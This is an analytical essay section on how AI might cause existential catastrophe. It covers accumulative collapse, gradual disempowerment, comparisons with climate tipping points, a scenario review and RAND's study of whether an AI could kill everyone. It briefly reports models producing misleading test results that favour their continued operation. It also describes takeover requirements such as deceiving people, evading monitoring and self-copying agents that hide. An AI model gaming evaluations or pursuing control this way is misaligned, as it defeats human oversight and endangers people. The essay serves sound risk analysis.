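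### Kasirzadeh's slow route to collapse

In the scenarios so far, the outage hits a society that was functioning well. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) asks what would happen if AI had already weakened that society. She calls a catastrophe decisive if one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms reduce society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases.

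Her illustration is set in 2040. AI systems produce propaganda tailored to each person, and people can no longer tell real records from forged ones. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people stop speaking freely and lose trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

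An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Order is harder to restore because, after years of disinformation, citizens don't believe officials. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions become less normal. Countries busy with their own crises can't help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

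In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in her scenario is blackouts affecting billions of people, which might be a global catastrophe even in a healthy world. Testing the theory would require comparing the effects of the same moderate shock on a healthy society and a weakened one.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast. It is also evidence that the world can recover from them, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021.

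### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that could happen without an attack. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

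If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would depend much less on people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge might lose to rivals that didn't. The winners could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer. In a mild version, people stay prosperous but lose their say over what the economy produces. In a severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford to live.

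Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American income has hardly changed in over a century, even though machines took over a great deal of work. They argue that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, while AI may compete with them in nearly all mental work. That is a reason to expect a different result this time, but it is still a forecast.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of this argument, because their governments also rely less on taxing workers. Many are authoritarian, which is consistent with the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Relying less on taxpayers seems to make bad government easier, but not inevitable.

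### Are the interactions demonstrated or assumed?

Some individual links in these accounts are well documented. Power failures cascade, and automated trading has amplified a fall in prices. The larger claim is that manipulation, job losses, surveillance and cyberattacks reinforce each other strongly enough to destroy a society's ability to recover. Kasirzadeh presents her scenario as a thought experiment and says that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and check the models against history. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) likewise presents its claim that existing AI magnifies other dangers as a hypothesis. It leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it can't show the net effect.

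Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedbacks that worsen the decline but none that slow it, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to organise resistance. But he is right that neither account examines resistance in much detail.

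The three outages support him, because each led people to make the next failure less likely or less severe. After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. Congress made reliability rules for the power grid mandatory in 2005. CrowdStrike began to release updates in stages.

### How a slow decline could end in a day

The idea that a small shock could suddenly have a huge effect is mathematically sound. Suppose each failed service causes an average of r further failures. If ten services fail at first and r is less than 1, the expected total is:

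total failures = 10 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the total is 20. Now suppose that growing dependence on shared software raises r by 0.05 a year. After six years, the same ten failures lead to a total of 50, and after nine years to 200. Most of that increase comes in the last three years, even though r rises steadily. After ten years r reaches 1, and the cascade stops only when people intervene or nothing is left to fail.

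Nobody has measured r for a whole society or shown that AI is raising it. Better back-ups, separate systems and the reforms that follow an outage all lower r. The accumulative theory therefore needs evidence that society is becoming fragile faster than people are repairing it.

Public reaction could also cause a sudden break. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. He argues that the expectation of advanced AI might likewise provoke a major social conflict before the technology arrives. Such a conflict could stop the decline or do great damage of its own.

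The loss of practical skills is a more concrete way for gradual disempowerment to end abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills once AI seems likely to replace them. Those skills are also a back-up when digital systems fail. Britain's benefits department, for example, could keep its phone lines and offices open because it still employed people to run them.

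A hypothetical water company can operate its pumps by hand as long as it has at least 50 trained staff. It starts with 200 and loses 10 a year without replacing them. A failure of the control software would be an inconvenience during the first fifteen years, but it would cut off the water once fewer than 50 trained staff remained, in the sixteenth. The company could find the problem in time by holding a yearly drill with the software switched off.

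## How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

Like Kasirzadeh, Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI with climate change. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he said that AI "might end up being more urgent", according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He called climate change a huge risk too, but said it was easy to recommend a remedy, which was to stop burning carbon, while he knew of no such remedy for AI.

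In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) uses the comparison to describe how fast AI might advance. He likens a "soft takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent gradually, to climate change, and a "hard takeoff" to a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week. He also compares people who dismiss AI risk with people who deny that humans are warming the planet. Officials have used the comparison to propose institutions. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments.

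Comparing AI with climate change can mean that the dangers are of similar size, that they work in similar ways, or that they need similar institutions. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, an asteroid and a pandemic could each kill a tenth of humanity, but the telescopes used to detect asteroids would not help against a virus.

### Do the two dangers work in the same way?

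| Feature | Greenhouse warming | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Warming depends on total emissions so far | Knowledge and published models accumulate, but harm need not follow the total |
| Measurable cause | Tonnes emitted | Computing power and test scores, neither of which measures danger |
| Physical law | Greenhouse gases absorb infrared | None connects capability with harm |
| Dose and response | Known for temperature to within a factor of about two | No agreed function |
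| Attribution | Models can simulate a world without emissions | Nobody can simulate a world without AI |
| Tipping points | Several identified, with uncertain thresholds | Proposed, but none located |
| Intelligent adversaries | The gas does not react to countermeasures | Attackers do, and AI systems might |
| Reversibility | Much of the warming lasts for centuries | Operators can switch off most systems, but nobody can recall a published model |
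| Speed | Decades to centuries | Minutes for an outage, decades for a social decline |

The largest difference is in how dose relates to response. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it. The IPCC estimates 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C, so a country that avoids emitting 100 million tonnes prevents about 0.00005°C of warming. The harm from that warming is much harder to estimate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne at $190, with a range of $120 to $340 depending on how heavily it discounted future losses.

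Advances in AI have no equivalent of the 0.45°C figure. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. No formula converts that 37-point rise into expected deaths. Researchers can use "scaling laws" to estimate how far a model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers add data and computing power, but these laws are of little use for forecasting what people will do with the model.

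It can be unclear even whether AI raises or lowers a risk. The panel reports that Mozilla, which used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws in its Firefox browser each month, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. Attackers could have used the same models to break in, so the net effect depends partly on who gets a model first. Test scores can also mislead, since a model that matched top virologists on one test gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

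It is also easier to attribute an event to climate change than to AI. Suppose simulations show that a heatwave would have a 1% chance each year without greenhouse emissions and has a 4% chance with them. Emissions then account for three-quarters of the present chance. Investigators of the November cyberattack on Britain's benefits department could look for traces of AI tools, but they had no way to simulate how likely the attack would have been without them.

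Climate policy has human opponents, and Yampolskiy points out that oil companies rejected concerns about warming despite knowing better. But carbon dioxide itself doesn't adapt to policy, whereas attackers can adapt to AI safeguards. If one AI company refuses them, they can try another, so a safeguard that worked in last year's tests may fail this year. AI systems may even distort the measurements used to assess them, a problem climate scientists don't have with thermometers. The United Nations panel warns that leading models are getting better at producing misleading test results that favour their continued operation.

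AI models that anyone can download are the closest match to carbon dioxide. Once developers release a model this way, they can do almost nothing to prevent its misuse, and copies can circulate indefinitely. The match is imperfect because better defences can make an old model less dangerous, while carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 still warms the planet today.

Yampolskiy compares a hard takeoff to warming of 100 degrees in a week, which is about 200,000 times as fast as present warming. The analogy conveys how little time a hard takeoff would leave, but it assumes such a takeoff rather than giving a reason to expect one. The best evidence of faster AI development, METR's study of Anthropic, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Yampolskiy's analogy with climate denial is weaker still, because the case for human-caused warming rests on measurements of a process already under way.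 He partly concedes this, accepting that doubts about future superintelligent AI deserve the milder name of "skepticism" because nobody can yet test such systems.

### Slow causes with abrupt effects

Yampolskiy describes climate change as gradual, and Hinton said that if people stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be okay". Both views may be too simple for parts of the climate that have tipping points.

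The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks, and flows back south at depth. Global warming adds rain and meltwater to the North Atlantic, which makes the surface water less salty and less likely to sink. The circulation then slows and brings less salt from the tropics, so the northern water becomes even less salty.

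In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a very simple model to show how this feedback could shut the current down. With temperatures held constant, his model reduces to:

f = q(1 − q)

Here q is the strength of the current as a fraction of its strength with no added fresh water, and f is the rate at which fresh water arrives, in suitable units. When f reaches 0.16, the current runs at 80% of full strength, and at 0.24 it runs at 60%. The highest value of f that the equation allows is 0.25, when the current is at half strength. If f rises to 0.26, the strong current collapses and only a weak flow in the opposite direction remains. Lowering f back to 0.24 would not restore the strong current, because in this model the extra fresh water would have to stop completely.

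The real ocean also has winds and eddies, so the half-strength figure can't be used to predict where it would tip. But Greenland ice cores record temperature jumps of around 10°C within a few decades during the last ice age, and many scientists link them to changes in these currents.

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. The IPCC calls a change abrupt if it takes three decades or less, as Keating explains in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* An April 2026 study that gave more weight to the climate models that best matched observations projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51% (±8 percentage points) by 2100 under intermediate emissions. A 2025 study that used a different method projected a weakening of only 18–43%. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026),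 some journalists mistook the 51% weakening for a probability of collapse.

Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrigendum*, a correction to their own study, that among the few simulations that continue past 2100, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) shuts down by 2300 in 25% of runs with low emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 70% with very high emissions. These figures are shares of model runs, not probabilities for the real ocean, and the models lack some important processes.

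Estimates of the AMOC's tipping threshold have fallen. A 2022 review put it at about 4°C of warming and a 2025 study at about 2.5°C, while another 2025 assessment suggested that the AMOC could become unstable above 1.5°C. There may be no single threshold. In a model used in *Radiative Forcing Path Dependent Temperature Thresholds for AMOC Tipping* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the AMOC collapsed at 2.2°C or 2.8°C of warming when greenhouse gases rose quickly. When carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, about a fifth of the present rate, the AMOC did not collapse even at 5.5°C because the deep ocean had time to adjust. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) also found that a fast enough rise could cause a collapse without any fixed threshold in temperature or carbon dioxide.

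Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research says that in the models the AMOC takes 50 to 100 years to wind down after tipping, though the models omit meltwater from Greenland, which could make matters worse. Governments would have decades to prepare but might be unable to prevent the shutdown. In one simulation of a full collapse under intermediate emissions, cold extremes approach −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. A collapse could also shift the monsoons, on which billions of people depend for food.

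A slow, steady cause can therefore have sudden effects, so the climate doesn't prove that society will have time to adapt if AI improves gradually. The speed of change may matter for AI too, since institutions, like the deep ocean, need time to adjust. But locating a tipping point takes a lot of evidence. Scientists have had Stommel's theory of the AMOC for over sixty years and continuous measurements since 2004, and their estimates of the threshold still differ by several degrees. No one has measured an equivalent of f or q for a proposed tipping point in AI, such as runaway self-improvement.

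### Fat tails and the size of the danger

How the dangers from AI and climate change compare in size depends heavily on their worst outcomes. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Deaths in wars have a fat tail, while adult height has a thin one because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

In the invented figures below, an event that kills ten times as many people is a hundred times less likely with the thinner tail, but only five times less likely with the fatter one.

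| Deaths | Chance, thinner tail | Expected deaths | Chance, fatter tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.4% | 400,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 100 | 0.08% | 800,000 |

The smallest disaster accounts for 90% of expected deaths with the thinner tail, but with the fatter tail the largest accounts for more than half, even though it is the rarest and there is the least evidence about it.

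The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to the climate in 2009. Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm, so they can't rule out extreme warming, and the probability they should give it falls slowly as the warming gets more extreme. Economists usually assume that a given loss hurts more the poorer people are. In Weitzman's model, that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem" and concluded that an analysis based on the most likely warming could miss most of the danger.

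William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. It implies that people would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does. The theorem also gives no usable policy, because if the expected losses from climate change, asteroids, engineered diseases and AI are all infinite, a government has no way to divide its budget among them. Weitzman himself did not treat infinity as literal advice. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to limit how bad an outcome can be, and that limit can determine the answer. With the table's fatter tail, expected deaths are 700,000 if disasters are counted only up to 100 million deaths, and 1.5 million if they are counted up to a billion. Including the generations who would never be born after an extinction would raise the limit far more.

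Evidence can reduce the uncertainty about extreme outcomes, and climate scientists have a lot of it. The IPCC considers it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 2–5°C of warming, based on physics, temperature records and the climates of the distant past. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to ignore unlikely disasters from AI, but it can't establish that they are worse than those from climate change. Hinton's claim about urgency is a little easier to defend, because a danger that might arrive within a few years can deserve attention first even if it is smaller.

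### An IPCC for AI

The IPCC, which two UN agencies created in 1988, does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess published work in cycles of about six or seven years and state how confident they are in their findings. For the 2021 report on climate physics, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and handled about 78,000 review comments. Governments then approve the summary line by line. This approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but afterwards governments can't easily disown the result. The 2021 report called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

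The International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, began in 2023 after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, leads the more than 100 experts who write it, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations advises them. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The writers control the text, so they can work much faster than the IPCC, but governments have not agreed to it line by line.

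The UN's AI panel is the closest body to what von der Leyen proposed. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but it can't set rules. It published its preliminary report within five months of the appointments, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

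The panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel has no authority to assess the nuclear pathway, one of the most direct routes to mass death.

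Many countries measure the atmosphere themselves, so the IPCC's findings don't depend on what oil companies choose to disclose about it. AI companies, by contrast, design most of the safety tests for their own products, and the United Nations panel says that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves unresolved how the panel's independence is secured. The UN replies in its *FAQ* that members must disclose their financial and professional interests and that UN officials do not review or approve the findings.

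The other obstacle is the speed of AI progress. The panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems would handle tasks three to eight times as long by the next annual report. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Copying the IPCC's thoroughness would make the delay worse, but an AI panel could adopt its open data and stated confidence levels without slowing down.

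### Comparisons that fit particular pathways better

Climate change is a good comparison when harm grows with a measurable total, as it would with waste heat from an economy of machines that build more machines. It also fits accumulative catastrophe, if someone can find a way to measure what is accumulating.

Nuclear weapons are a better guide than climate change to AI in early-warning systems, where each side has minutes to decide and fears that the other will act first. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton has also compared AI with the birth of nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison also fits the control of the largest training runs. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China 15%, so an agreement between the two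 governments could cover 90% of it. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because anyone with the file can copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

A pandemic is a closer comparison than climate change for AI agents that copy themselves. If their number doubles every week, a two-week delay in responding leaves four times as many to remove, so early detection helps more than a stronger response later. Unlike a virus, an agent could also deliberately hide or choose its targets.

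Finance is the best comparison for organisations that all depend on the same AI model. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks held similar mortgage investments and looked safe when examined one at a time. Regulators now make large banks show that they could survive a hypothetical severe recession. Regulators could similarly ask hospitals and power companies to show that they could operate for a week without a widely used model. But no authority can supply trained engineers or replacement equipment within hours, the way a central bank can lend money to a failing bank.

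## Do the proposed causal chains survive close examination?

Comparisons with climate change or finance can suggest where to look for danger, but can't show whether a particular chain of events would lead to disaster. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism recommend examining each proposed chain, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind it. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.) The two critics claim no special knowledge of AI, and expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit.

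Researchers have examined the proposed pathways in several ways without starting from a probability. Some have collected and counted the published scenarios, one has drawn six of them as chains of cause and effect, and a team at RAND has asked whether an AI system could physically kill everyone.

### Ninety-five scenarios in eight families

In November 2026, news outlets reported on AIxrisks, a review of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, the reviewers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58, each describing at least one complete pathway to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. They found 95 scenarios in these documents and sorted them into eight families.

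In four of the families, people lose control to AI, either because a single system, several independent systems or a coordinated group of systems takes power, or because people gradually hand over authority. In two more, a few people gain power through a totalitarian regime supported by AI or through growing inequality as machines replace workers. In the last two, AI makes people more destructive through inventions with fatal consequences or automated war.

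RBC-Ukraine reports 60, 1 and 3 scenarios in these three groups, which adds up to 64, not 95. The second figure looks wrong, because a group of two families should contain at least two scenarios. If the 60 is right, loss of control accounts for 63% of all the scenarios, and more if some of the missing 31 also belong in that group.

None of the eight families is ecological, though one could include damage to ecosystems, since a fatal invention might be an organism that nothing in nature can resist. The reviewers were looking for scenarios in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, so they would have excluded one in which reefs and forests died but the human population recovered.

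Where reviewers search also affects what they find. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes what appears to be the same project. The reviewers took their first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to give AI systems the goals that people intend. Many of the forum's writers worry about AI systems with the wrong goals, so a search there will turn up plenty of scenarios about such systems, however likely they are.

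The reviewers warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not show how likely that family is. Suppose 60 loss-of-control scenarios each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and two war scenarios each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. If at most one scenario could happen, the total chance would be 0.06% for loss of control and 0.2% for war, even though loss of control had thirty times as many scenarios. The count also depends on how finely reviewers divide the stories, since the same takeover carried out with two different weapons could count as one scenario or two.

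People also write scenarios for reasons other than forecasting. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe events in which all or almost all humans are killed. They present these as avoidable possibilities and hope that publishing them will build support for prevention. That aim is reasonable, but a scenario can be useful as a warning without being probable.

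A pathway counts as complete if it runs through to the final outcome, but some of its steps may have no evidence behind them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the unstated assumptions behind ideas of existential risk from AI, describe the central concern as power-seeking systems that seize control of critical infrastructure or even of humanity. A scenario can include that step without explaining how it would happen. The AIxrisks review is probably more useful for the sequence of events it sets out for each family. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, one of the reviewers, says these sequences should help people notice the early signs of a dangerous process, and RBC-Ukraine reports that experts can use them to judge how realistic each stage is.

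### A chain made of data and a chain made of fiction

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) drew causal chains for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each chain follows one example scenario from a hazard through an event to a consequence. Chin gives no probabilities or estimates of severity.

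In the environmental model, growing demand for AI leads companies to build more data centres, which use a lot of energy. If that energy comes from carbon-intensive sources, emissions rise and damage the environment. Chin notes that the harm builds up continuously, with no single event setting it off.

In the model of sudden loss of control, developers build and deploy a superintelligent AI system whose aims conflict with human survival. The system creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. Chin acknowledges that this sequence comes from a work of fiction and that some readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic.

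The table compares the support for each link, using evidence from the earlier sections.

| Chain | Link | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Demand for AI leads to more data centres | Measurement: their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 |
| Environmental | The data centres use coal and gas power | Estimates of present emissions, and projections for later years |
| Environmental | The emissions warm the planet | Physics and measurement: about 0.005°C from thirty years at 350 million tonnes a year |
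| Environmental | Warming harms the environment | Strong evidence for warming as a whole, of which AI's share is small |
| Sudden loss of control | Developers build a superintelligent AI system | Forecasts |
| Sudden loss of control | Its aims conflict with human survival | Theory, and tests in which AI agents acted without permission |
| Sudden loss of control | It makes biological weapons and builds drones | A fictional scenario |
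| Sudden loss of control | Everyone dies | A fictional scenario |

Good evidence supports every link in the environmental chain, but the chain ends at "environmental harm", which falls short of a catastrophe as Chin defines it. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk requires several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. For the environmental harm to cause millions of deaths, emissions would have to be far higher or a tipping point would have to be within reach already. Chin also classes the environmental risk as linear, which fits the steady relation between emissions and warming but does not account for tipping points.

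The loss-of-control chain ends in extinction, but evidence supports only the first half of it. Chin explains that arguments for a sudden takeover usually don't describe the physical steps. They rest on the idea, discussed earlier, that gaining power helps with almost any goal, and on the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. People who make these arguments treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, whatever method it uses, so they concentrate on stopping development in time or getting the system's goals right, and pay less attention to what would happen afterwards.

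Chin pairs each risk with a historical precedent, and the precedents vary in the same way. The precedent for environmental damage is the thinning of the ozone layer by industrial chemicals, which harmed people who had no part in the trade. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. The precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government. The coup shows how quickly a state can lose control to an organised opponent. But the Chilean generals already had soldiers and weapons, and the causal chain has to include a way for an AI system to acquire the equivalent.

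Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in a causal chain needs its own evidence, because support for one step doesn't carry over to the others. For example, a model's ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is not evidence about whether people could restore power after an attack. They add two steps that many scenarios skip. Efforts to intervene have to fail while the disaster is spreading, and attempts to preserve or rebuild human life have to fail afterwards. If either succeeds, the pathway ends in something less than an existential catastrophe, though other pathways may still be open.

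### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

Another way to test a causal chain is to look for places where it could break. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first would be false if scientific obstacles or a government ban on research stopped AI from becoming that powerful. The second would be false if extremely powerful systems had goals that didn't lead them to destroy humanity, or if people could reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals did.

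A 2025 RAND study examined another way the causal chain could break. An AI system might be powerful, hostile and free of human control, and still fail to kill everyone because there are too many people in too many places. Michael Vermeer, the RAND physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

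They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear-armed states have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an AI system launched every one at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter and could rebuild the population.

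The study treats the start of a nuclear war separately. CityNews Toronto's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports RAND's conclusion that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

Pathogens came closer. Vermeer's starting point is a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99% of people. With 8.2 billion people alive, the sum is:

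8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough to revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to bring the population below 5,000, the threshold forecasters use to define extinction.

The total number of survivors is less reassuring than it looks because they would be thinly spread. If they were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and about nine in ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. Survivors would have to find each other and then feed themselves without any of the services they had relied on. A metropolitan area of 20 million would still have about 2,000 survivors, so a few large groups could plausibly form.

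Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI system would then have to infect them or kill them some other way. If only one person in 10,000 escaped infection, there would again be 820,000 survivors, even if the disease killed everyone else.

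The team therefore called pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but they were reasoning about hypothetical diseases. No known disease combines near-total lethality with rapid spread between people. In the RAND report's scenario, according to CityNews Toronto, humans rather than an autonomous AI system oversee and carry out such an attack.

### Heating the planet on purpose

Vermeer's team found that ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, if necessary near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could leave people with nowhere on Earth to live. Each year the world makes more than that weight of plastic and emits more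 than 100 times as much carbon dioxide.

Extreme warming is the only pathway RAND found in which an attacker would not have to hunt down scattered survivors, because the heat would reach everyone. It also depends most on extrapolation, because the climate would be far outside any range that people have measured. Vermeer doesn't say in the article how hot the Earth would become.

The harm would arrive more slowly than in a nuclear war or a pandemic. A forcing of 20 watts per square metre, more than five times that of doubled carbon dioxide, would warm the planet by about 0.7°C in the first year and by 6°C in about a decade, given the heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu used for their countdown. This is far faster than present warming, and farmers could hardly adapt. But this calculation assumes that all the gas enters the air at once, whereas factories would need years to make it.

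Those years would give people a chance to notice. Vermeer says that an AI system would have to evade international monitoring, which has detected a much smaller release before. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying chemical. By 2019 they had traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. To release 300 million tonnes over ten years, an attacker would have to emit more than 2,000 times as much each year.

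Monitoring is not perfect, since those emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone reported them. Even after detection, gases this long-lived would keep warming the planet after the factories closed. Secret production on the necessary scale seems very unlikely while people run the world's monitoring stations and can inspect its factories. It would be easier for an AI system that already controlled the stations and factories.

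### What the AI system would need

RAND's team identified four things that an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity. They believe the attempt would fail if any one were missing.

- It would have to set extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
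- It would have to keep going without people, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

The last requirement is demanding for present AI systems, which run on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips that people make. An AI system that killed those people too early would soon shut down, leaving survivors. To avoid this, it would first need something like the self-building industry discussed earlier.

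The need for physical control is also easy to underestimate. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh complains that some scenarios confuse intelligence with power. He points out that in the thought experiment about an AI system that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, the system would need planning permission for its factories, and protesters would block the bulldozers. His objection is weaker if the system can deceive the planners or command armed machines, but anyone proposing such a scenario then has to explain how the system gained that ability.

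Vermeer says that none of the RAND scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely difficult to carry out. But he considers it plausible that someone will build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

His claim is also limited to the three methods the team studied. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, people die as a side effect of machine industry, so the AI system would not need to aim for extinction. It would still need to control physical systems and be able to work without people. RAND's list therefore fits deliberate attacks better than it fits extinction as a side effect.

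So the team did not strongly confirm its hypothesis. Vermeer writes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not completely impossible. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis difficult to refute, since any scenario about a future AI system depends on abilities that nobody has yet observed. The study is most persuasive about nuclear weapons, whose number and power are roughly known. It is less persuasive as a general argument, because finding no reliable method among the three it examined doesn't rule out others.

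### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns about such dangers, replied that RAND had tested the wrong event. It argued that people who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender.

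That is about 0.013% of the Dutch population. The same share of today's world population would be roughly one million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had lasting control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked, so it would not need a single attack that reached every village and island. The system could also recruit people by manipulating their beliefs or paying them with stolen money.

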